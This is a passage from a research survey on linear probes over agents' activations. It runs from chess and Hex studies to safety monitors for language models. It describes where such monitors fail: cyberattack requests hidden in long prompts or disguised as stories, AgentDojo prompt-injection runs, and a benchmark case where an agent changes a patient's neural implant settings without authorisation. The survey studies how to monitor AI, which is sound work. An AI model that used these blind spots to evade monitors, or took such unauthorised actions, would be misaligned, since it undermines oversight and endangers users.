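where c is the value of the concept in a position. The penalty on absolute weights sets many of them to exactly zero, so the probe reads only a small part of the layer. For yes-or-no concepts, they passed the weighted sum through a sigmoid, which turns it into a probability, and used equal numbers of positive and negative positions. They fitted a separate probe for every concept, layer and checkpoint, and compared the results with probes on the raw input and probes for random targets.

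The probes recovered Stockfish's total score with an R² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards, once the network had trained for 64,000 of its million steps. Many concepts started to become readable at around 32,000 steps. Accuracy for whether the opponent threatens checkmate rose throughout the network, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. For some other concepts, such as Stockfish's measure of threats, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then dropped, because the later layers had either discarded the information or encoded it nonlinearly. Several pawn concepts were barely readable anywhere. A second training run gave similar results.

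The fixed set of human positions makes these comparisons over training possible. AlphaZero's own games change as it improves, so the mix of positions and concepts in self-play data would have changed along with the network. The labels depend only on the board, so they stay fixed along with the positions and the fitting procedure, and any change in accuracy must come from the network.

*Playing Dumb* (2026) uses the same kind of label to probe Maia-2, a chess model whose predictions depend on a player's skill level, for 172 yes-or-no concepts. It compares the model's representations across skill levels by changing only that input and keeping the weights fixed.

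### What the human positions leave out

We cannot learn from human games how accurate the probes would be in AlphaZero's own games, let alone in positions that neither humans nor AlphaZero reach. Accuracy on balanced data can also overstate how reliable a probe's positive predictions would be in ordinary play, where the concept may be rare. Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of positions, and a probe correctly classifies 95% of the positions with the concept and 95% of those without it. In ordinary play, only about 16% of the positions it flags would contain the concept.

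McGrath and colleagues warn that a penalty on absolute weights suits spatial concepts badly. Their example is a network with one activation per square that is positive when the opponent's queen stands there and can be captured. The probe may keep weights only for the squares where this happens often. A simplified calculation shows how strongly this depends on the data. Let each activation be 0 or 1, leave out the offset, and let pᵢ be the share of positions in which the queen can be captured on square i. At most one of these activations is 1 at a time, so the formula above separates into one term per square, pᵢ(wᵢ − 1)² + λ|wᵢ|, and the best weight is

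wᵢ = max(0, 1 − λ/(2pᵢ))

The correct weight is 1. With λ = 0.01, the largest value tried for numerical concepts, a square with pᵢ = 5% gets a weight of 0.9 and a square with pᵢ = 1% gets 0.5. Below 0.5%, the weight is zero, so the probe misses the threat on that square even though the network represents it as clearly there as anywhere else. More games of the same kind would not fix this readout failure unless the investigator also lowered λ.

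The largest errors in the published results also had a pattern. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 0.05% of test positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

In this case the errors may come more from the label than from the probe. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured, while AlphaZero's network probably does. McGrath and colleagues treat these errors as a difference in how the two programs evaluate positions. A similar problem affects any concept that involves judgement, because a low score may only mean that AlphaZero evaluates something differently from Stockfish.

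They also point out that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept, as with the lock and the lamp. The held-out positions can't rule this out, because they come from human games too.

### AlphaZero's own games

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and humans lack, so human games alone would not do. They first compared the two sources. They recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and calculated the rank of each set, which is the number of independent directions that its activations span:

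| Layer | AlphaZero's games | Human games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 728 | 730 | 7,616 |
| 19, before the network splits into two outputs | 8,269 | 7,857 | 16,384 |
| 23, in the part that suggests moves | 6,771 | 6,544 | 16,384 |

The inputs are about equally varied, but at layer 19 AlphaZero's games span at least 8,269 − 7,857 = 412 dimensions that the human games do not. A minimum-norm probe fitted to these human positions would put no weight on any direction outside their span, whatever the network encodes there. The size of the difference is less certain, because rank counts a direction no matter how little the activations vary along it, and a larger sample of human games would probably cover some of the missing directions. Human games may also span directions that AlphaZero's games lack, which can't be detected by comparing ranks.

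On the same hardware, the trained AlphaZero always plays the same move in the same position, so repeated games from the normal starting position would be identical. Schut and colleagues therefore started 1,308 games from positions in an encyclopedia of openings. The data are on-policy from those positions onward, but their variety comes from human opening theory.

The researchers then kept only positions where the final AlphaZero and a version 75 points weaker on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, preferred different moves. The paper describes sampling 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games for this purpose, and reports that the set used to derive concepts contained 3,974. No human labels exist for unknown concepts, so the researchers looked for directions along which the activations were consistently higher in the line of play AlphaZero's search had chosen than in an inferior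 line.

Choosing positions where the two versions of AlphaZero disagree gives much more data on what it learned late in training than a random sample would. However, these positions are not typical of AlphaZero's games, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy in general. The method also omits every position in which both versions make the same mistake, and these may be the most important positions for someone looking for dangerous states.

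Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn the concepts by giving puzzles to four grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the players found its move 6 to 42 percentage points more often on new puzzles than they had on the first set. This suggests that the concepts are more than artefacts of the dataset, but the evidence is weak because the study had only four players and no comparison group.

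To check their method, they also built a dataset of matched pairs by taking 100 positions from grandmaster games that contained a given piece and removing that piece from a copy of each. In ordinary games, a missing queen usually means the game is near its end, so a probe might detect the stage of the game instead of the queen. Removing only the piece breaks this link. The resulting directions ranked about 99% of held-out comparisons correctly at layer 19, and often needed only about ten examples.

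### Generated boards in Hex

A year before, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) had used only constructed positions in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, a study of an AlphaZero-style agent that plays Hex on a 9 × 9 board. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their two sides of the board with an unbroken chain wins. Players learn to recognise patterns called templates. One template is the bridge, in which two pieces of one colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can fill the other, so the connection is safe.

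Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each of nine templates. They placed the template at different points on an empty board and added enemy pieces at random. In the negative examples, they moved the template's own pieces to random cells. This kept the overall statistics of the board the same, so a probe can't succeed by counting pieces. They also made a second version of each dataset, with extra pieces connecting the template to the player's sides of the board, so that using it wins the game immediately.

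The Hex study adapted the control task by scrambling the boards instead of the labels. It applied the same rearrangement of cells to every board, which preserved all the information but destroyed the shapes that matter in Hex. Most templates had high selectivity against this control. The ladder templates, which run along the edge, did not, perhaps because they can appear in so few places that a probe can detect them even on scrambled boards.

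Selectivity was somewhat higher when the template could win the game immediately. The network represented these immediate wins best in its last layers, and templates that would help only later in the game best in its middle layers. Both kinds of board contain the same template, so this comparison depends on the investigators' control over the rest of the board.

### Behavioural tests on constructed boards

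A probe can find information that the agent never uses, so Lovering and colleagues also tested the agent's play on 100 further boards for each template, arranged so that the agent would lose unless it used the template correctly. By the end of training, it could correctly use all seven templates that help a player connect. The other two concern cells that a player should leave empty because filling them achieves nothing. The agent still made pointless moves in 25% of the tests for these two templates, and its probe scores for them were also lower.

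The agent's normal games would have been poorly suited to such tests. Its training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so once victory is certain it often plays moves that contribute nothing. From one such position, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. An observer might wrongly conclude that the agent had failed to detect the connection it needed. The constructed positions avoid this problem because a wasted move in them loses the game.

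The forced positions all involve a chain that one side is about to complete, so the agent might pass by learning a general rule about blocking chains without recognising the individual templates. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the results differed somewhat between templates. They also found that play improved earlier in training than probe accuracy did, probably because the agent's tree search first finds how to use a template and the network then learns it by imitating the search.

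They point out that their generated boards may never occur in self-play, and that human games are also outside AlphaZero's usual distribution. Both kinds of data are off-policy, but human games are probably closer to the agent's experience because both players are trying to win. A board with randomly scattered enemy pieces may resemble nothing the network was trained on.

A high score on these boards shows that the network can represent a template when the surroundings are arbitrary, but not that the same probe would work in the middle of a real game. An investigator could test this fairly easily, because a program can find and label templates in self-play games.

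### Self-play between checkpoints

Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, followed the method of McGrath and colleagues on 4 × 5 and 6 × 6 boards. Because no archive of human games exists for such small variants, they had all the saved checkpoints of their agents play one another, with noise added to the choice of moves. They sampled 10% of the positions until they had 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples of each concept.

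Each checkpoint reached only some of these positions in its own games. The pool includes weak games by early versions and strong games by later ones, and the noise adds positions that no version would have chosen. Because the dataset stays the same across checkpoints, changes in probe accuracy reflect changes in the network, as they do with human games.

By the end of training, the agent on the smaller board played nearly perfectly and drew almost all its games, which is the expected result of optimal play. Yet the probes found only a weak representation of whether its own king was in check. Half the positions in the probe data were positive examples, so a shortage of examples can't explain the low score. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that knowing about checks helps less on a small board, where there are few legal moves anyway. The agent on the 6 × 6 board did develop a representation of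 check.

On the 6 × 6 board, the probes could also detect a material advantage and an available checkmate before the network had been trained. The network has connections that pass information directly from one layer to a later one, so the probes could probably read these properties from a nearly intact copy of the input.

Hammersborg and Strümke warn that their approach may be harder to use outside games. A simulation must produce examples like those the agent would meet in its "true environment", or quirks of the synthetic data may interfere with the probes. In chess, the simulator and the true environment are the same, so only the frequencies of positions can be wrong. A simulated road may also differ from a real one in ways that directly affect the activations.

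### Unfamiliar starting positions in chess

Investigators can also change a game's starting position while keeping its rules. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on each player's back row, which makes memorised openings useless. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) used it to test probes on a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search but is much weaker at Chess960.

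For standard chess, they used the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions that experts have sorted by theme. They chose six themes, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (protected squares deep in enemy territory). Strong players then selected and labelled 240 positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each theme. The table shows accuracy in per cent for logistic regression, a standard linear probe:

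| Theme | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard, tested on Chess960 | Trained and tested on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 77.0 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 77.2 | 70.4 | 62.9 |
| Control of the centre | 70.6 | 69.2 | 65.9 |
| Knight outposts | 79.6 | 67.9 | 58.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 72.9 | 63.3 | 61.4 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 81.8 | 72.6 | 70.4 |

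Lomasov and colleagues also tried two other kinds of probe. In all 18 combinations of theme and probe, accuracy was lower on Chess960 than on standard chess, by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and by 7.6 on average. Only four of the drops exceed 10 points, so the 10–20% drop reported in the paper's abstract overstates most of these results.

The paper concludes that the model relies on memorised patterns rather than an abstract understanding of the themes. The last column of the table makes this hard to establish. It gives the scores of the refitted probes, which should be the ceiling in a crossed test, but with logistic regression these probes did worse than the transferred ones on every theme. These scores therefore can't be used to tell whether the probe failed to read out a representation or the model lacked one.

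Sample size is one likely reason. With five-fold cross-validation, each refitted probe had 1,024 input activations but only about 32 positive training examples. The test results are also imprecise. If a probe's true detection rate for a theme is 75%, the rate measured on 40 examples has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, almost as large as the average drop. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop in every comparison, but it could easily explain the differences between themes.

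The Chess960 positions may also be inherently harder for the model to interpret, as Lomasov and colleagues suggest, even though they tried to match the complexity of the two sets. Different experts labelled the two sets, and they may have had different standards for a good example. Any of these could lower accuracy even if the model represented the themes equally well in both games. Several hundred more labelled positions, with some from each game rated by the same experts, would help to separate the explanations.

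Accuracy was highest in the early layers, at 70–85%, and fell to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues interpret the drop as a drift away from human concepts. But the early layers are close to the model's input, and the paper reports no comparison probe on the raw board, so part of the early accuracy may come from the input.

The main sources of positions in these studies compare as follows:

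| Source of positions | Strength | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own episodes (Sokoban) | Correct labels for future behaviour | States the agent avoids; data change at each checkpoint |
| Human games (chess) | Same positions at every checkpoint | Positions that arise only in the agent's play |
| Agent's games, chosen by disagreement (chess) | Many examples of knowledge gained late in training | Mistakes that both versions share |
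| Generated boards (Hex) | Control over correlations and rare patterns | May not resemble real games |
| Noisy games between checkpoints (small-board chess) | Large, balanced datasets from weak and strong play | Needs a faithful simulator |
| New starting positions (Chess960) | Tests probes where familiar openings are absent | Few labelled examples; difficulty may change too |

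## Probes on language-model agents

A chess network receives a board position in the same form whoever played the moves, whereas a language-model agent's state is the whole interaction so far. The agent's policy is the model's rule for picking the next token (a word or part of a word), and each token it picks becomes part of the next state.

The policy writes only some of the text in a language-model agent's trajectory. Users write the opening message, and the environment supplies the tool results. If a probe is applied to opening messages, its inputs are drawn from ρ, the distribution over first states, which is the same for every policy. On-policy and off-policy data first differ at the model's first reply. If another model wrote that reply, the probed network may be processing a context it would never have created, such as a transcript in which the assistant has just sent a password to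 a stranger.

With fixed weights, a model produces the same activations for the same text, whoever wrote it. Off-policy data differ from the model's own trajectories in which texts occur and how often, and sometimes in whether a label makes sense. The label "this reply is harmful" can be true of the text alone, but "the model is lying" can't, because a false statement from another model doesn't show what the probed model would have said instead. Some datasets, such as Emami and colleagues' partly model-written plans, mix on-policy and off-policy text.

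If one model gives each token of a 200-token reply a 10% higher probability than another model does, the first model is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million, times as likely to write that reply. Ratios this large make the coverage bound useless for individual texts, which is another reason to define coverage by kinds of text.

### Synthetic training data and real conversations

Most people who build safety probes train them on text that a language model wrote on request. Serious failures are rare in ordinary use, so recordings of a model at work contain few examples, and someone has to find and label each one. Checkervarty notes that labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts people most want to monitor. Asking a language model to write a conversation of a given class provides both the example and its label.

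McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes this way to detect conversations in which a model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. When they asked GPT-4o for examples directly, the results relied too much on particular words, so they had it first invent varied situations and then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed samples that a classifier could label from individual words such as "trivial". The probes used activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B.

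The six test sets included chatbot conversations, medical transcripts and doctor–patient dialogues. Five contained natural text, and the sixth, a set of tool-calling conversations called ToolACE, was synthetic. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 on such data in its workshop abstract. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the compute, because they reuse activations that the monitored model has already computed.

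The test was easier than real monitoring in some respects. GPT-4o labelled the test conversations as well as the training data, and McKenzie and colleagues discarded those with middling or uncertain ratings, although their own annotations of a subset agreed well with GPT-4o's labels. They also used equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor detected 55%. If 1% of real traffic were high-stakes, only about 30% of the conversations this probe flagged would be high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a more expensive model.

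Adding as few as 32 samples from the test sources to the training data significantly improved the probes. With more such samples, the probes outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, and the synthetic data still helped when 256 real samples were available. McKenzie and colleagues treat the gap between probes trained with and without these samples as an estimate of what to expect when on-policy data on a dangerous behaviour are unavailable. This estimate may well be too optimistic, because whether a situation is high-stakes depends mostly on what the user has written, and the added samples came from existing datasets rather than from Llama's own conversations.

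### Long prompts and conversations with several turns

A probe can also fail because of how it combines information from different parts of the context. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect users' requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes without long prompts, then tested them on attack requests hidden among whole code repositories. They built these test prompts in a similar way to their benign long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

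A probe on a language model computes a score for each token and then has to combine the scores. The table shows what happened with different ways of doing this:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe (weighted average) | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
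| Attention probe, highest average over 10-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Sum of the highest token scores from 20 probe heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a request of 100 tokens contributes only about 0.01% of a plain average of the token scores, so the benign text almost entirely determines the result. Taking the highest score avoids this problem, but every additional token adds another chance of a false alarm. The windowed probe requires several neighbouring tokens to score highly together, which keeps both missed requests and false alarms low.

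The choice of threshold may explain part of the failure. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on validation data without long prompts, and penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The attention probe flagged no benign long prompts, so a lower threshold might have caught some of the attacks it missed, but error rates at a single threshold are not enough to tell.

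Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The windowed probe did almost as well without any long training examples, with a weighted test error of 2.64% compared with 2.38% for the probe trained on long prompts. It assumes that an attack inside a long prompt looks, over a few tokens, like an attack in a short one. That seems to hold when someone pastes a complete request into a lot of code.

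The assumption is less plausible for multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts harmlessly and becomes malicious over several turns. The training data included synthetic conversations of this kind, but the windowed probe missed about a quarter of the attacks. It missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as parts of a story. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. They also passed uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combined system had a lower error than either classifier alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since deployed misuse probes based on this work.

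### How many samples, and of which kinds

Checkervarty measured how much synthetic data different probes need. The probes detect whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply is harmful to a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. The test data contains 6,462 conversations from fourteen distributions, four for each of the first two concepts and six for instruction-following. Four language models wrote the training samples. Checkervarty trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT with 10 to 590 of these samples, repeating each size with eight random draws. The instruction-following probes fell well short of their ceiling.

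To compare the resulting learning curves, Checkervarty fitted the formula

AUROC(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where n is the number of samples, L is the starting level, U is the level that the curve approaches, and k controls its steepness. At n = m, the fraction equals half of U − L, so m is the number of samples that achieves half the possible gain. Its median was 22 for high-stakes, 22 for harmful and 164 for instruction-following.

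Instruction-following might need more data because each kind of conversation is harder to learn, or because learning one kind helps little with the others. Checkervarty separated these explanations by labelling every sample with the test distribution it was written for. For each distribution, probes then trained on samples of its own kind, on the full mixture, or on the mixture without its own kind. Real conversations from the same sources as the test data provided a second version of the experiment:

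| Median over the test distributions | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-kind samples for half the gain, synthetic | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Mixed samples needed to replace one own-kind sample, synthetic | about 1 | about 2 | about 5 |
| Same, real | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Share of the gain without the own kind, synthetic | 95% | 90% | about 67% |
| Same, real | 95% | 76% | 51% |
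| AUROC when trained on one kind and tested on the others, synthetic | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Same, real | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The first row shows that a single kind of sample is about equally easy to learn under all three concepts. The corresponding numbers on real data range from 9 to 17. The concepts differ in how well one kind of sample can substitute for another. It hardly matters which kind the samples belong to under high-stakes, but under instruction-following, most of a mixed training set contributes little to any particular test distribution.

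Checkervarty measures how much of the gap each of the two explanations accounts for, using base-10 logarithms. The mixed half-gain size for instruction-following was almost ten times that of the other concepts (a log difference of 0.99), while the own-kind size was only 1.6 times theirs (0.21). Difficulty within each kind thus accounts for 0.21/0.99, or 21%, of the gap, and coverage for the other 79%. On real data, coverage accounts for 66%.

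The failures chosen for instruction-following suggest why it behaves differently. In one of its distributions, the bad reply is an unjustified refusal. In another, it repeats an earlier answer after the user has supplied a new document. A probe trained on the refusals can succeed by detecting refusals, which doesn't help it recognize a repeated answer. The probe can therefore learn a cue specific to one kind of conversation instead of the concept itself. The average activation directions for the different kinds were about equally orthogonal under all three concepts, so their geometry gave no advance sign of this problem.

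Transfer between kinds gives a rough way to plan a dataset. If there are K kinds and T is the AUROC on kinds outside the training data, Checkervarty estimates the number of mixed samples needed to replace one own-kind sample as

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

With perfect transfer (T = 1), R is 1. At chance (T = 0.5), R equals K, because only one sample in K is useful. For instruction-following on real data, the formula gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. For individual distributions, it was within a factor of two of the measured value in 12 of 14 cases on real data and 8 of 13 on synthetic data.

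Probes trained on synthetic samples of the right kind levelled off at AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.96 as more were added, while those trained on real samples of the same kind reached 0.99 to 1.00. On ToolACE, the high-stakes set closest to an agent's work, the average AUROC after 590 synthetic samples was 0.82, compared with at least 0.96 on the other three high-stakes sets. The mean ceiling for the four sets was 0.981. Even if the other three ceilings were 1.00, ToolACE's would be at least 4 × 0.981 − 3 ≈ 0.92, so the activations contained information that the probe had not learned to extract when trained on synthetic samples.

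The study varies the source of the training text, but Gemma is not one of the sources, and the "real" samples come from existing datasets and constructed replies, so the study measures transfer between kinds of off-policy text. Checkervarty also cites a 2026 paper by Kirch and colleagues on off-policy training data, which found that the method of generating data matters most for behaviours defined by a response's intent rather than its surface form. Lying and sabotage are presumably such behaviours.

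### A web agent in two formats

A probe can fail to transfer even when all its data are on-policy. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites, with at most ten steps per task. At each step, the model had to choose from a list of the actions available on the page. The researchers counted any action not on the list as hallucinated. The model often tried to use a search box that the page didn't have.

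This failure is common and a program can label it, so ordinary runs supplied plenty of examples. The 300 episodes contained 2,071 actions, of which 32.6% were hallucinated. Aghzal and colleagues split the data by episode and fitted linear probes at several points in the text. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.80. Probes at the point where the model began to identify the page element did better.

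The original prompt listed the actions in JSON. Aghzal and colleagues then ran the same agent on the same 300 tasks with the actions in a numbered markdown list, and asked it to answer in that format. The probes trained on the JSON runs were substantially less accurate on the new runs. Both datasets are on-policy, since the same model chose every action. But the software that formats the list is part of the agent's environment, and changing it put the agent in states that never occurred in the JSON runs.

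The probe's direction also had less effect on behaviour in the markdown runs. Adding it to the activations made 85% of hallucinated actions valid in the JSON runs and 58% in the markdown runs. In both, 7% of valid actions became hallucinated. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 41 and 31 hallucinated actions, respectively, in which case the 27-point drop would have a standard error of about 10 points.

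Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the probe's direction is tied to the prompt format. That is plausible, but they don't report a probe refitted on the markdown runs, so the decline could also mean that the new format weakened the representation itself. The runs also differed in the pages the agent saw, because a different action leads to a different page. In a separate experiment, the researchers removed the action that the agent had originally chosen at the first step. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28% of cases. Two formats can therefore lead to quite different sets of pages, even on identical tasks.

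The agent also relied on different information in different states. In about half of the valid steps, it had used the same page element before. When the researchers corrupted the action list in these steps, the agent could still recover the element from its history. Episodes that end early or seldom return to a page would contain fewer such steps, so a dataset can include many websites and still cover these steps poorly.

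### Harmful trajectories and who produced them

In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) trained probes to classify an agent's entire trajectory as safe or unsafe. They used activations from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 9,487 trajectories from six benchmarks. Only 2,075 of these trajectories (22%) came from running the two models as agents, all in AgentDojo, a test environment in which tool results contain malicious instructions.

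Even this part is only partly on-policy for either model, because Jiao and Anderson pooled the two models' runs. They trained probes on Qwen3-4B with both Qwen's and Llama's runs, and did not publish separate scores for the two. The other benchmarks are off-policy or synthetic. OpenAgentSafety contains runs by five other agents, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, and TraceSafe edits harmless trajectories to make them unsafe.

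With training data from all six benchmarks, a linear probe on Qwen3-4B had a mean macro F1 of 80.7%. The best of three existing safety classifiers had 62.3%. Jiao and Anderson then trained the probe on five benchmarks at a time and tested it on the sixth:

| Test benchmark | Trajectories | Trained on all six | Trained on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 571 | 95.0% | 85.4% |
| TraceSafe | 2,250 | 77.5% | 41.7% |
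| ATBench | 1,000 | 93.5% | 59.8% |
| ASSEBench | 2,293 | 85.2% | 73.5% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 1,298 | 67.9% | 56.2% |
| AgentDojo | 2,075 | 65.1% | 58.8% |
| Mean | | 80.7% | 62.6% |

The mean fell by 18 points, leaving the probe only slightly ahead of the best existing classifier, which now scored 61.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe's mean fell to 58.3%. Versions that combined several probes or layers did better, reaching 65.7% on Qwen3-4B and 63.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. Each benchmark defines "unsafe" in its own way, so some of the decline may come from conflicting labels rather than unfamiliar activations. The first column of scores uses only a held-out fifth of the test benchmark's trajectories, while the second uses all of them.

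AgentDojo had the lowest linear-probe score when its own data were in the training set. Labeling every AgentDojo trajectory "safe" gives a macro F1 of 45%, because only 369 of them are unsafe. The label depends on whether the agent carried out the malicious instruction, and in many safe trajectories the agent saw the same instruction but didn't follow it. These trajectories are a good test of whether a probe detects what the agent did or only that the situation was dangerous.

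Jiao and Anderson also tracked a probe's score over the course of a trajectory. In one ASSEBench case, a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent eventually changes them without authorisation. The score was already 0.81 after the patient's request, before the agent had acted. An agent that went on to decline the same request would have started with the same score. A probe trained on labels for whole trajectories can learn which requests tend to end badly, which is a serious weakness in a monitor that has to stop a particular action.

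To find out why some harms transfer poorly, the researchers compared openly harmful content with unsafe tool use, where the danger depends on how an action fits its context. For unsafe tool use, they took 180 pairs of trajectories with identical messages and actions. In the unsafe trajectory of each pair, the description of the tool the agent calls lacks information, such as what its inputs mean. The outputs of existing safety classifiers did not distinguish the two trajectories, but a linear direction in Qwen3-4B's activations ranked 98% of held-out pairs correctly. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never called, the direction's accuracy was close to chance, so it was not simply detecting a poor description.

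The directions for the two harms were nearly orthogonal. In ATBench, after Jiao and Anderson removed the direction common to both harms, probes had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own harm and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other. A dataset full of harmful requests may thus cover unsafe tool use poorly, much as one kind of instruction failure covered another poorly.

The edited pairs control the comparison well, but nobody ran the agent again after the edit. In the unsafe member of each pair, the agent takes an action it chose when the tool had a full description, and it might have chosen differently without one. The result shows that the probed model represents the mismatch when it processes such a transcript, but not how its activations would look in a run where it was about to make the mistake itself.

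### Programs that a model wrote and judged itself

The clearest evidence about transfer between on-policy datasets comes from code. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), Campos, Klassert and Ulges had Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b each write up to ten programs per problem and then judge, yes or no, whether each program was correct. The researchers ran tests to find out which programs worked. They tried to predict, without running the code, whether each program was correct and whether the model's verdict was right.

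They compared several signals. One was confidence, the probability that the model gave to its answer. Another was a linear probe on the activations just before the answer. A third probe used only six dimensions, which Campos and colleagues selected because copying them from one input to another made the model switch its verdict. The table shows average AUROCs when training and test programs were in the same language (before the arrow) and in different ones (after it), among Python, C++ and Java:

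| Signal | Qwen3-Coder, verdict | Qwen3-Coder, program | gpt-oss, verdict | gpt-oss, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 → 0.643 | 0.759 → 0.755 | 0.542 → 0.536 | 0.696 → 0.691 |
| Linear probe | 0.761 → 0.668 | 0.878 → 0.790 | 0.774 → 0.668 | 0.859 → 0.693 |
| Six-dimensional probe | 0.758 → 0.728 | 0.861 → 0.810 | 0.713 → 0.646 | 0.846 → 0.666 |

Confidence predicted the verdict almost as well as before, but it was already a weak predictor. The six-dimensional probe was the most robust for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts. Probes on random six-dimensional subspaces did much worse, so having few dimensions does not alone explain this advantage. The six-dimensional probe had no such advantage for program correctness or for gpt-oss.

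Campos and colleagues also fitted a probe in every language, so their results contain the ceilings that the web-agent study lacks. These are the AUROCs of the linear probe for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts:

| Trained on | Tested on Python | Tested on C++ | Tested on Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.670 | 0.628 | 0.636 |
| C++ | 0.636 | 0.874 | 0.701 |
| Java | 0.670 | 0.739 | 0.740 |

A probe trained on Python scored 0.628 on C++, while a probe refitted on C++ scored 0.874. The C++ activations evidently contained a strong linear signal that the Python probe did not recover, so this was mainly a readout failure. On Python, by contrast, a probe trained on Java did as well as one trained on Python, and neither did especially well.

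Changing the benchmark lowered scores more. The linear probe for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts scored 0.480 when trained on the competition problems of LiveCodeBench and tested on the practical library tasks of BigCodeBench, while a probe refitted on BigCodeBench scored 0.639. For gpt-oss, even the refitted probe scored only 0.507, so there was almost no signal for a transferred probe to recover. Predictions of program correctness transferred better. Probes and other signals trained on LiveCodeBench scored between 0.575 and 0.656 on BigCodeBench, not far below those trained on BigCodeBench.

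Much of this success came from recognising hard problems. Campos and colleagues fitted a probe for program correctness to Qwen3-Coder's activations at the end of the problem description, before the model had written any code. Its AUROC was 0.891, compared with 0.886 for a probe that had access to the finished program. When they compared only programs for the same problem, every method's AUROC after a change of language fell to between 0.58 and 0.64. A high score for correctness can therefore mean that the probe detects which tasks the model usually fails, which is useful for deciding what to test but not for choosing between two solutions.

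On-policy data were easy to collect in the web and code experiments because the failures were common. About a third of the web agent's actions were hallucinated, and each coding model failed often enough to supply hundreds of examples. Dangerous behaviour is seldom so frequent, and none of these experiments compared on-policy with off-policy training data for it.

The AgentDojo runs could support a small version of the crossed test, because Qwen and Llama attempted the same tasks under the same attacks and a program labelled the results. An investigator could feed both sets of runs to Qwen and include the transfer test missing from Allchin's comparison. The main obstacle is the small number of examples. The two models produced only 369 unsafe trajectories between them, and the investigator would have to divide these by model and then into training and test sets.

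## Ways to collect rarely visited and dangerous states

When dangerous states are too rare to collect by waiting, an investigator can push the agent towards them, place it in them directly, or construct inputs that depict them. All three methods change how often states occur in the data, and some also produce activations that the agent would never have in real use.

### Random actions and other players' states

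The simplest procedure is to let the agent play for a while, make it take some random actions, and then let it continue. Witty, Lee and colleagues (*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2018) did this in Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points by travelling along the lines of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They let their DQN agent play for 100 to 900 steps and then made it take 10 or 20 random actions.

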